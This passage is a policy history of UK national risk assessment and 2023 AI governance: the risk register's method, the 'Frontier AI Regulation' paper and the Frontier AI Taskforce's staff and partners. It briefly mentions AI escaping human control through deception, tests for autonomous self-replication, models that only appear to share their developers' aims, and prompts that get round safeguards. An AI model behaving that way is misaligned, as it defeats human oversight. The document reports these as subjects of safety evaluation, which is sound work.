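A new respiratory virus is an example of how this process could leave out a catastrophe. The responsible department first had to choose a reasonable worst-case scenario. For a new infectious disease, this gave the estimate of up to 100 deaths that *Future Proof* had criticised. In a speech republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), Arbuthnot compared this figure with some 211,000 deaths from Covid-19. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,000, which is more than three points on a five-point scale where each point represents a tenfold increase.

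Suppose officials had considered the more severe version and, for illustration, that a pandemic on this scale comes once in 200 years and a small outbreak once in ten. Over two years, the chance of the pandemic would be about 1% and that of the outbreak about 19%. The outbreak would therefore score more than a point higher for likelihood and look like the sensible one to plan for.

Averaging could then make the pandemic look milder than it was. If the pandemic scored five for four of the seven kinds of harm and one for the other three, its average would be 3.3. Each point on the scale represents a tenfold increase in damage, so a score of 3.3 instead of five is equivalent to dividing the damage by about fifty.

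Even if officials had not discarded a threat to humanity's survival as too unlikely, they could have scored its impact no higher than five, the same as a disaster from which the country recovered within a few years.

The method suited its purpose in some ways. A local resilience forum can plan for flooded roads or a shortage of hospital beds, but it cannot usefully plan for a scenario in which everyone dies. Hargreaves defended the two-year horizon by arguing that officials could say more about a risk over a short period, but Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

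### What officials changed

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the NSRA's method for the Cabinet Office in 2021, during the Lords inquiry. It recommended looking further ahead and using a range of scenarios where a risk is very uncertain. Officials heard two of the main criticisms of the method from the Academy as well as from existential-risk researchers.

The table sets out the main differences between the old system and the one behind the 2022 assessment and the 2023 register.

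| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon for accidents and natural hazards | Two years | Five years |
| Horizon for deliberate attacks | Two years | Two years |
| Risks in the public register | 38 | 89 |
| Main pandemic scenario | Influenza | Any new pathogen |
| Chronic risks | In the same assessment as acute risks | In a separate process |
| Timetable for the NSRA | Every two years | Continuous review |

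The longer horizon hardly changes the ranking of rare hazards with a steady annual probability, because they all go up by the same amount. In the illustration above, moving from two years to five raises the chance of the severe pandemic from 1% to about 2.5%, or 0.4 of a point on a scale where each point is a tenfold increase. The reform helps most with hazards that are growing quickly, because officials now have to consider how dangerous these will be in five years.

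The longer, five-year assessment period does not apply to deliberate attacks. An engineered pandemic is one of the two threats that worry Ord most. Officials would still use a two-year period to judge the likelihood of terrorists causing one, but would use five years for a laboratory accident involving the same pathogen.

The public register grew from 38 risks to 89 largely because officials disclosed far more of their work in 2023. Their classified assessment of 2019 had already included about 130 risks. The Lords committee had asked for more disclosure, complaining of an unwarranted "culture of secrecy". But a longer register also makes it harder to decide where to spend money. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, had told the committee that even a list of 38 risks gave little guidance on this.

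CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) called the new edition "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its longer horizon, broader view of pandemics and greater openness. It also listed ten areas for improvement. One was the pandemic scenario, in which 2.5% of people who fell ill would die, a rate officials had taken from the 2011 influenza strategy. If half of a population of 67 million fell ill, about 840,000 people would die. CLTR still considered the rate too low, and the government's own advisers on pandemic modelling had written in 2018 that they could not rule out a higher one.

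CLTR also wanted officials to develop more scenarios for war between great powers, such as a long conflict between the United States and China or an attack on the gas and oil pipelines from Norway. It asked what would happen if several disasters struck at the same time, for instance an attack on a NATO member, a cyber attack on the electricity grid and the release of a biological agent in London. Any defence analyst might raise these concerns, and they have no special connection with longtermism.

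### AI in the registers

Several websites treated the 2023 register as an official warning about AI. Two typical headlines were Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* and Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report*. Readers could easily conclude that officials had assessed AI and added it to the list of threats to the country.

Officials called AI a "chronic risk", but the National Risk Register (NRR) assesses only acute risks. The Cabinet Office stated that chronic risks "are not included in the NRR" and explained that leaving them out made the register more usable for emergency planners. *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (Global Government Forum) reported that officials mentioned four chronic risks for context: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime,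 and AI. None of these is among the 89 risks in the register. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) said that the government had "dropped" chronic risks, which is a fair description of the change.

Officials wrote only briefly about AI, and in a fairly upbeat tone. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists AI in its foreword as one of the technologies "transforming our world". A longer passage, partly reproduced by OODA Loop, begins with the "many opportunities" of AI systems, including faster progress in pharmaceuticals. Officials added that the government's new AI taskforce aims to speed up such uses. They also referred to a planned central function for identifying and monitoring AI risks, an idea from that year's AI white paper.

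The distinction between acute and chronic risks affects how organisations plan. For each acute risk, the register sets out the capabilities the country would need to respond and recover, which a hospital or an electricity company can use to make plans. AI had no entry of its own, so planners had nothing equivalent to work from. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it a shame that officials had not updated their treatment of the chronic risks, given how serious they were.

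CLTR complained that AI was missing from the acute risks, although officials had acknowledged that its dangers could be acute or chronic. Its examples were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation made worse by AI. The register already covered some of these under other headings, including cyber attacks, whose impact rating officials had just raised from limited to moderate. A separate AI entry might therefore have counted the same disaster twice. That objection does not apply to a loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI system acts outside human control, because it fits none of the existing headings.

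In practice, responsibility for AI went to the science department, which set up a Central AI Risk Function with its own AI risk register. Ministers told an MP that they would start publishing this register from spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Meanwhile, a UK Government review of its resilience work described AI as a chronic risk that can make acute risks worse.

A new edition of the National Risk Register replaced the 2023 one in 2025, and in it officials again referred to AI as a chronic risk. In July of that year the government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, the product of the separate process it had promised two years earlier. The analysis has seven themes. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age*, an article by a defence company, lists the four risks under technology and cyber security:

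- changes in cyber threats;
- growing reliance on digital platforms;
- the dominance of global technology companies;
- the effects of AI's use and capabilities.

The government had finally given AI its own assessment, but classed it as a slow pressure on the country rather than a possible emergency.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that officials keep all the risks in the register under review and already cover AI as a chronic risk in the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

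In 2023 CLTR asked for AI to be listed among the acute risks, but officials left its classification unchanged in the next edition of the register. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that CLTR and its allies controlled the government's view of AI. The officials who compiled the register were evidently less receptive to CLTR than the ministers planning the Bletchley summit at the same time.

### How Future Proof's proposals fared

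The table below compares *Future Proof*'s risk management proposals with what happened, and lists others who wanted similar changes. It omits the proposed defence software authority, which has little to do with assessing national risks.

| Proposal | What happened | Others who wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more attention to future and unlikely risks | Partly adopted, through the five-year horizon | Lords committee, Vallance, Royal Academy of Engineering, Covid-19 Inquiry |
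| Clarify the reasonable worst-case scenario | Partly adopted, with a broader pandemic scenario | Lords committee, Royal Academy of Engineering, Covid-19 Inquiry |
| Assess vulnerability | Planned for chronic risks, but missing from the 2023 register | Lords committee |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | Not adopted, though ministers created a weaker post | Lords committee |
| Set up an independent institute | Not adopted | Lords committee, Letwin, Covid-19 Inquiry |
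| Create a red team | Still a recommendation in 2024 | Lords committee, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, Covid-19 Inquiry |
| Lower the Treasury's discount rate | Not part of the risk reforms | Letwin and the Lords committee criticised discounting |
| Evaluate the electricity grid | Related work on solar storms | Lords committee |
| Lead international work on extreme risks | For AI, the Bletchley summit | Lords committee, on risks in general |

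*Future Proof* had most success with recommendations that many other people also supported. By the end of 2021, the Lords and the Royal Academy of Engineering had both told officials to look further ahead, and the government's chief scientific adviser agreed. Vallance and two of his predecessors had also said that each risk needed more than one scenario. Ord and colleagues may have strengthened the case, but officials would probably have made some change of this kind without them. The government would probably have worked on solar storms without them too. It published a strategy for severe space weather in September 2021, three months after *Future Proof*, but it had published an earlier one in 2015.

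The Lords inquiry gave longtermist organisations useful support on discounting, through two arguments that do not depend on longtermism. The Lords concluded that the Treasury's rules favour short-term gains and discourage departments from spending on prevention. Letwin told them that the standard method was unsuitable for insuring against rare disasters.

Alex Thomas, a programme director at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, gave evidence to the Lords. In 2022 the institute published its own report on managing extreme risks, which argued for stronger leadership from the centre of government. This argument resembles the reasoning behind the Chief Risk Officer, but it is a common view among people who study Whitehall.

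Ministers responded to the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer in December 2022, when they published a resilience framework and announced a Head of Resilience. The new official would issue guidance and encourage good practice, but would not have the power to hold ministers to account, as Ord had wanted, or to audit their departments, as the Lords had wanted. Ministers also promised Parliament an annual statement on risk.

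In its August 2023 response, CLTR asked officials to name the department or team responsible for each risk, set deadlines for reducing it and explain who would check that the work was done. In substance, these were the three lines of defence that *Future Proof* had recommended two years earlier, and much of this was still missing. The 2023 register was worse than the 2020 edition in one respect, because it left out most of the material on what the government was doing about each risk.

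The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, gave new support to the proposal for an independent institute. It recommended a statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it independently, regular use of red teams, and an end to reliance on single worst-case scenarios. The Inquiry based these recommendations on what had gone wrong in the Covid-19 pandemic. The proposed body would cover civil emergencies in general, as the Lords' office would have done, rather than Ord's narrower list of catastrophes.

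## How government AI policy changed between March and September 2023

While Cabinet Office officials were preparing a risk register that treated AI as a slow-moving problem, Rishi Sunak's AI policy was changing quickly. In March 2023 his government thought it too early to regulate the companies that build large AI models. By September he had called an international summit on AI safety, and a unit meant to build up British AI was researching the dangers of AI instead. His government passed no new law on AI in those six months, but ministers changed how they spent money and what they asked other governments and companies to discuss.

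### March and April: growth first

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, set out the original policy. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wanted existing regulators to apply five general principles, including fairness and accountability, to uses of AI in their sectors. She planned no new legislation at first. Officials conceded that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would probably not fall within any single regulator's remit, but thought it "premature" to take specific action on them.

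The white paper mentioned existential risk in a box about risk assessment. Officials promised a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can do) and biosecurity risks from AI. They added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. One press account later claimed, a little unfairly, that the white paper dealt with existential risk in four words. CSER published a response in which a researcher from one of its joint programmes called the promise encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it.

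The subject was therefore already in the policy in March, but at low priority. Officials also suggested that the government could require companies to report any model above a certain size, an idea that became important later. Such a rule could work because developers need enormous computing power to train the largest models, and computing power is easier to measure than data or talent. Officials asked for views on how to measure it in the consultation that followed.

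Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. A foundation model is a large AI system that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for infrastructure for these models and for AI in public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and help the economy grow. Safety was part of the plan, and Donelan called it the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust, rather than that AI might cause human extinction.

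At about the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter also called for new regulators, certification and rules on liability. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI policy, names the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth among the signatories. The history is useful, but it comes from GovAI, and Markus Anderljung took part in some of the events it describes.

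In April Hogarth wrote a widely read *Financial Times* article about the race to build "God-like AI", which he thought could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He argued that governments and developers could still slow the race. He was an investor in AI companies, including Anthropic.

Some MPs and peers also thought the white paper too weak. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the open letter when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called the policy "toothless exhortation". He objected that nobody would regulate AI development in areas that had no existing regulator, a concern that does not depend on worrying about human extinction.

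### May and June: the meeting at No. 10

In May Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies at No. 10: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Accounts differ on who led the conversation. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, the group was politely discussing economic opportunities when Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November, and they agreed to let the government test new models before release. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 news report, write that the chief executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

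Both versions could be true of the same meeting, but they differ on where the idea for a summit came from. The chief executives may have encouraged Sunak to hold a summit Britain was already planning, or they may have suggested it themselves, in which case the companies helped choose the forum where governments would discuss them. The general idea dates back to at least 2018, when a Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI.

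The dates in TIME's account are also hard to reconcile. Sunak supposedly asked his visitors why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, published that statement on 30 May. But TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, so around 22 May. Either Sunak had heard about the statement in advance or the sources merged two conversations.

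The statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three chief executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak responded that he was looking "very carefully" at the issue.

Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June. In a speech to a technology conference in London on 12 June, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

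Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in the same month. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says the Taskforce's main job was to "lead vital AI safety research". Hogarth described the £100 million as the largest sum that any country had committed to AI safety. Ministers had announced the same £100 million in April for infrastructure and public services. This new purpose for an existing budget is the best evidence that the change in policy went beyond Sunak's speeches.

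### The "Frontier AI Regulation" paper

In the white paper and the April announcement, officials wrote about "foundation models". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed special rules for the most capable models and did much to bring the word "frontier" into later policy. The table groups the paper's twenty-four authors by affiliation. It counts those with more than one affiliation under GovAI or an AI company where either applies.

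| Affiliation | Authors | Of whom lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | – |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI company | 1 | – |
| CLTR | 1 | 1 |
| CSER | 1 | – |
| Universities, think tanks, a law firm and others | 10 | – |

A third of the authors therefore had jobs at AI companies, and one of the ten in the last row had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The authors credit three people with much of the writing, research and convening: Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Two years earlier, Anderljung and Leung had written the AI section of *Future Proof* with Jess Whittlestone. Whittlestone had since moved to CLTR and was another of the paper's six lead authors. The authors state that none of them necessarily agreed with every claim and that their employers had not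 endorsed the paper.

Anderljung and colleagues count a foundation model as frontier AI if it is highly capable and "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They give four examples of such capabilities:

- helping someone without training to make a biological or chemical weapon;
- producing persuasive disinformation aimed at individuals, with little human effort;
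- carrying out cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale;
- escaping human control through deception.

The word "could" matters in the definition because the authors did not think any model then in use was this dangerous. They argued that regulators should assume the next generation might be, since nobody could reliably predict when a dangerous ability would appear. As a rough test, a regulator could start with models trained using more than about 10^26 computing operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then.

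Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is too imprecise for legislation. It also depends on what a model might be able to do, which a regulator cannot measure before a developer has built it, so the regulator has to go by the model's size and cost. "Frontier AI" then means whatever the richest companies are building next, and those companies know far more about it than anyone else.

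The argument for regulating these models starts with the difficulty of knowing what they can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers make it larger, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, can improve suddenly, though the paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step. Even when developers know about a danger, they struggle to prevent misuse because people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards.

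Finally, models spread, partly because using one costs far less than training it. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites. If a regulator waits until a hospital or bank starts using a model, criminals may already have a copy. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments should oversee the use of frontier AI and also its development, which the white paper had avoided regulating.

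This is a good argument for acting early, but it raises a problem for the proposed solution. According to the paper, other developers often match a new result within one or two years. Strict rules for the leading companies would then bring only a short delay, unless regulators also tracked dangerous abilities as they appeared in smaller and cheaper models.

### Standards, registration and licensing

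Under the proposed system, governments would work with AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop safety standards. Developers would have to register and report on frontier models so that regulators could see what they were building, and the law would protect whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, a regulator could name and fine companies that broke them, or the government could require a licence.

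The initial standards would require developers to assess a model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep watching for new dangers after release.

A licence to release a model would work somewhat like approval for a new medicine, which a company can sell only after proper testing. A licence to develop one would go further, because the developer would need permission before building the model. The paper defends this on the grounds that someone could steal a model before release and that companies use models internally first. It compares such a licence with the special certificates that American authorities require for experimental aircraft. However, it says that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and supports licensing only if evidence shows a risk of large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate.

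The most common objection is that licensing would entrench the leading firms. A company such as Microsoft can easily pay for audits, lawyers and security staff, but the same costs might keep a new competitor out. In their paper, Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that developers should not release dangerous frontier models openly until they can do so safely, which would hurt companies and researchers who compete by giving models away. The programmer Jeremy Howard, who gave feedback on the paper, was among those who warned that the approach would concentrate power.

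Anderljung and colleagues write that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that governments should combat this, for example by subsidising smaller developers. They also warn of regulatory capture and suggest waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. Ritchie and colleagues defend regulation by arguing that a high threshold would affect only a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone.

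That defence weakens over time if the threshold is fixed. Ritchie and colleagues report that the computing power used for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about twenty months. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but the newly exempt models might then be just as dangerous as the ones that first justified the rules.

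The objection is persuasive against development licences, because several of the people proposing them worked for the companies that could most easily get one. It is much weaker against reporting and outside testing, which cost less and make it harder for companies to hide problems. Britain did not introduce licensing, and in October 2023 Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate". If the leading companies benefited from British policy that year, it was through voluntary agreements.

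### The briefing, the guide and the new name

CLTR presented the paper at No. 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and to a director and a deputy director from the science department, according to an August CLTR memo that journalists saw. Whittlestone was also informally advising several of the department's policy teams.

Few think tanks could arrange a briefing like this. But the memo is CLTR's own account of its work, and attendance doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded. The meeting also came after Sunak had announced the summit and appointed Hogarth, so it could have affected what the summit covered but not his decision to hold one.

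In its response to the white paper consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR told the science department that so much had happened since March that parts of the policy could soon be out of date. The developments it listed included the government's own commitment to lead on AI safety. CLTR had warned in 2022 that policy might fall behind, but events had moved even faster than it expected. It asked officials to prepare to regulate frontier models and to start a voluntary scheme in which leading companies would share information on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. It also recommended the "three lines of defence" from *Future Proof*, this time for the planned central AI risk team.

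In August CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). It recommended exploring licensing, registration and legal liability for the developers of increasingly capable systems. Whittlestone and Shahar Avin of CSER had helped to write both the guide and the July paper, which helps explain their similarity. The guide also proposed "red lines" against using autonomous AI in power supply or the nuclear deterrent, similar to *Future Proof*'s proposal on nuclear command.

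In other ways the guide was broader than the July paper, covering data privacy, the environmental cost of training models, and job losses. Janjeva and colleagues thought there were often more useful ways to classify AI risks than by whether they were existential. They urged the government to invite people whom AI had already harmed to the summit. They thought that experts' disagreement about which AI risks mattered most made it more likely that the loudest voices, often from industry, would shape policy to suit themselves. They also noticed that Sunak now regularly talked about safety while the white paper still put investment first.

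Companies were also adopting the word "frontier". That summer OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose stated aim was to advance safety research. In September ministers renamed Hogarth's unit the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would focus on frontier AI.

Officials could have picked up the term from CLTR, GovAI or the companies. Staff from CLTR, GovAI and three of the forum's four founding companies (all but Anthropic) helped write the July paper, so it may be impossible to separate their influence. Leung's career shows how closely they were connected. TIME reports that in October 2023 she left OpenAI and took a large pay cut to become chief technology officer of the government's new AI Safety Institute.

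### Why the policy changed

A summit on AI safety in 2023 would have been unlikely without ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, shortly after Sunak became prime minister, and had about 100 million users by early 2023. GPT-4 followed in March. But ministers knew about ChatGPT when they published the white paper, and still chose to wait. Officials may have been slow to catch up, since they had based the white paper on a policy paper from July 2022, but ChatGPT still does not explain the shift between late April and mid-June.

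The scientists' warnings fit those dates better. Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction was published shortly before Sunak's June speech, in which he said "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. It is much harder for a prime minister to ignore widely reported warnings from some of the field's best-known scientists than to ignore a think tank.

This explanation overlaps with the one about a network of donors. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, organised the letter calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, funded by Open Philanthropy, organised the statement on extinction. The most effective advocacy of 2023 may therefore have come from American non-profits that shared some backers with CLTR and GovAI. Although donors could pay for the organising, there is no sign that they bought the signatories' opinions, and Hinton gave up a job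 at Google to say what he thought.

The companies' access to government also mattered, though it is hard to tell how much. Their chief executives met Sunak at the decisive moment, and the resulting agreement imposed no legal obligations. Later events suggest that the companies had the stronger position. According to TIME, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have allowed much deeper tests. The companies ruled this out. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake. They thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies, because without their cooperation the government would have no access to the models at all.

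None of this shows that the companies persuaded Sunak to worry about extinction. If TIME's sources are right, he raised the risks himself. He also had other reasons to be interested in AI. Ritchie and colleagues mention his extensive Silicon Valley connections and his search for economic growth, and point out that Britain has less influence over AI than the United States, the European Union or China. A summit and a testing unit gave Sunak an international role without requiring him to regulate an industry he wanted to attract.

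Sunak's preferences also help explain why governments responded differently to the same technology. In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI to its draft AI Act. In October President Biden ordered American developers to report on the training and safety testing of systems more advanced than any then in existence. Sunak relied on voluntary access and diplomacy. All three had seen ChatGPT and heard the scientists' warnings, so those cannot explain why Sunak chose a different approach.

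The think tanks' advocacy is the weakest explanation for the timing. Haydn Belfield of CSER said groups like his had been lobbying the government for years. Ministers had become more receptive, but "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." As an effective altruist, Belfield had an interest in playing down claims of undue influence, but the order of events supports him. Matt Clifford told an effective altruism conference in June that most people working in policy were still unfamiliar with the audience's arguments about AI risk, which suggests those arguments had not yet persuaded Whitehall.

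Informal influence is harder to rule out. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student of the AI safety researcher David Krueger, had worked in the science department as an AI policy adviser since April. The history by Ritchie and colleagues offers little evidence on this point. They attribute the change mainly to ChatGPT, public warnings and Sunak's ambitions, and they do not mention CLTR's briefing at No. 10 in their account of 2023.

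The think tanks probably had more effect on what Sunak's government did with its new interest in AI safety than on the interest itself. By the time he decided to act, people at CLTR and GovAI had spent years working out what a government could do, and could offer officials a definition of the most dangerous models and a list of tests and reporting rules. He would probably have held a summit without them, but it might have given less attention to future models and more to the AI people were already using.

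## Who staffed and advised the Frontier AI Taskforce

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023, the science department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI models. By the end of October, Hogarth had a research team, a seven-member advisory board and eleven partner organisations. Journalists reported that these people and groups had many ties to effective altruism and AI companies, and most of those ties were real. But while donors linked to effective altruism had funded nearly all of the Taskforce's non-profit partners, they had no known connection to most members of its advisory board.

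### The chair, the board and the first researchers

Hogarth took no salary and continued to work as an investor. He reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, while the science department's top civil servant, Sarah Munby, remained responsible for the Taskforce's spending. Ollie Ilott, who had run Sunak's domestic private office in Downing Street, became its director.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September, in which Hogarth named the first members of the advisory board:

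- Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who had led a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models do what people intend
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
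- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the board's vice chair, who was also helping to prepare the summit

Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described Krueger's role as consultative, but critics later treated him as a central figure in the Taskforce.

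The department's one existing researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, Krueger's doctoral student. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" the government's efforts to invest in AI safety. Krueger had studied under Bengio, and all three had some part in the Taskforce or the policy behind it. Such ties are common in academic fields and don't require a shared philosophy or donor, but they mean the three men's opinions may not have been independent.

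Hogarth measured his progress by the researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from three when he arrived to 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. This is a crude measure, since a team could reach 150 years without anyone who knew much about biology or cyber attacks. In September he gave a House of Lords committee a more useful figure. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he had hired ten people with real frontier expertise, at a time when companies were offering such people ten times as much to stay in the private sector.

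The pay gap probably affected who applied. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted it could not match the companies' salaries and would have to "compete on mission". Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a much stronger reason to accept a large pay cut than someone who sees it as a useful office tool. Many people with the first view belonged to the effective altruism movement or knew people who did.

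In June, Hogarth had appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to join him. Someone unconnected to him soon copied the appeal to the EA Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, adding that Hogarth seemed to take existential risk from AI seriously. In October, Hogarth thanked AI researchers around San Francisco who had been telling people they knew to join, without his knowledge. The movement could therefore supply a good share of the applicants without anyone planning it.

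### What the partners were there to test

Hogarth argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework". His team would run evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. A researcher might give a model the software that hackers use and see how far it gets into a practice network. He prioritised tests for cyber attacks and biological weapons because he considered them urgent matters of national security.

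The Taskforce relied on outside organisations for much of this expertise. The table lists all eleven of its partners as of 30 October and marks those known to have received money from donors linked to effective altruism.

| Partner | Type | Work with the Taskforce | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit | Risks from models slightly beyond the frontier | Yes |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | The same programme | Yes |
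| RAND | Non-profit | The same programme | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Links with other scientists | Yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | Tests for social effects | Yes |
| Trail of Bits | Company | Cybersecurity | – |
| Advai | Company | Weaknesses in AI systems | – |
| Faculty | Company | Help that AI might give to criminals | – |
| Gryphon Scientific | Company | Life sciences | – |
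| Apollo Research | Non-profit | Deception and loss of control | Yes |
| OpenMined | Non-profit | Software for sharing safety research | – |

Two of the Taskforce's partners, ARC Evals (now called METR) and Apollo Research, worked on the dangers closest to existential risk. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models were capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that they could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. Apollo Research looked for models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

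Other work was closer to ordinary policing or security, which people can value without caring about distant generations. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty would examine, under contract, how AI can improve human abilities in specialised fields. According to CFOtech UK, Faculty would assess how much a language model could help an inexperienced wrongdoer, and whether future systems would make the problem worse.

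For the first day of the summit, the Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth also secured more computing power by helping the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for public research. *Future Proof* had recommended something similar in 2021.

Several of the people testing the companies' models had worked for or with the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, who directed Trail of Bits' work, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. These ties made the tests less independent than Hogarth's remark about homework suggested, but a team with no such experience would have struggled to design them.

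### Counting the ties to effective altruism

Three tests help show whether a person had a tie to effective altruism: whether a donor linked to the movement had paid for their work, whether they worked for an organisation that such donors funded, and whether they openly identified with the movement. Only the first test, donor funding, applies to partner organisations.

The second test counts only grants to a person's own laboratory or institute at the time of the appointment. If grants to any part of a university counted, Gal would qualify because Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute, which had nothing to do with his appointment. Including former employers would add everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017.

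Six of the nine people on the board or in the two academic posts have no known tie on any of the three tests: Keast-Butler, Collins, van Someren, Stokes-Lampard, Clifford and Gal. Of the other three, Christiano ran an organisation that such donors funded and had publicly supported the movement's ideas. Krueger had grants for his laboratory but described himself as not quite an effective altruist. Bengio qualifies only because Open Philanthropy had given $2.4 million to Mila, the large AI institute he founded.

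Politico reported in September 2023 that donors from the movement had funded three of the Taskforce's first four partners. Hogarth's report had separate entries for four partners: ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. Trail of Bits, a commercial firm, is presumably the one those donors had not funded. The proportion changes if Redwood Research and RAND, which he mentioned under ARC Evals' entry, are also counted, and changes again with the partners he added in October.

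| Group | Number with a funding tie |
|---|---|
| The four partners with their own entries in September | 3 of 4 |
| Those four plus Redwood Research and RAND | 5 of 6 |
| All partners by 30 October | At least 6 of 11 |
| Previous employers that Hogarth listed for his early researchers | 3 of 5 |
| Advisory board | 2 of 7 |
| Advisory board plus Gal and Krueger | 3 of 9 |

The three employers are Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. The other two are DeepMind and Microsoft. Hogarth did not say how many researchers came from each, so nobody can calculate a share of the staff from this list. If only open identification with the movement counted, the board's total would fall to one of seven, or one of nine with the two academics included.

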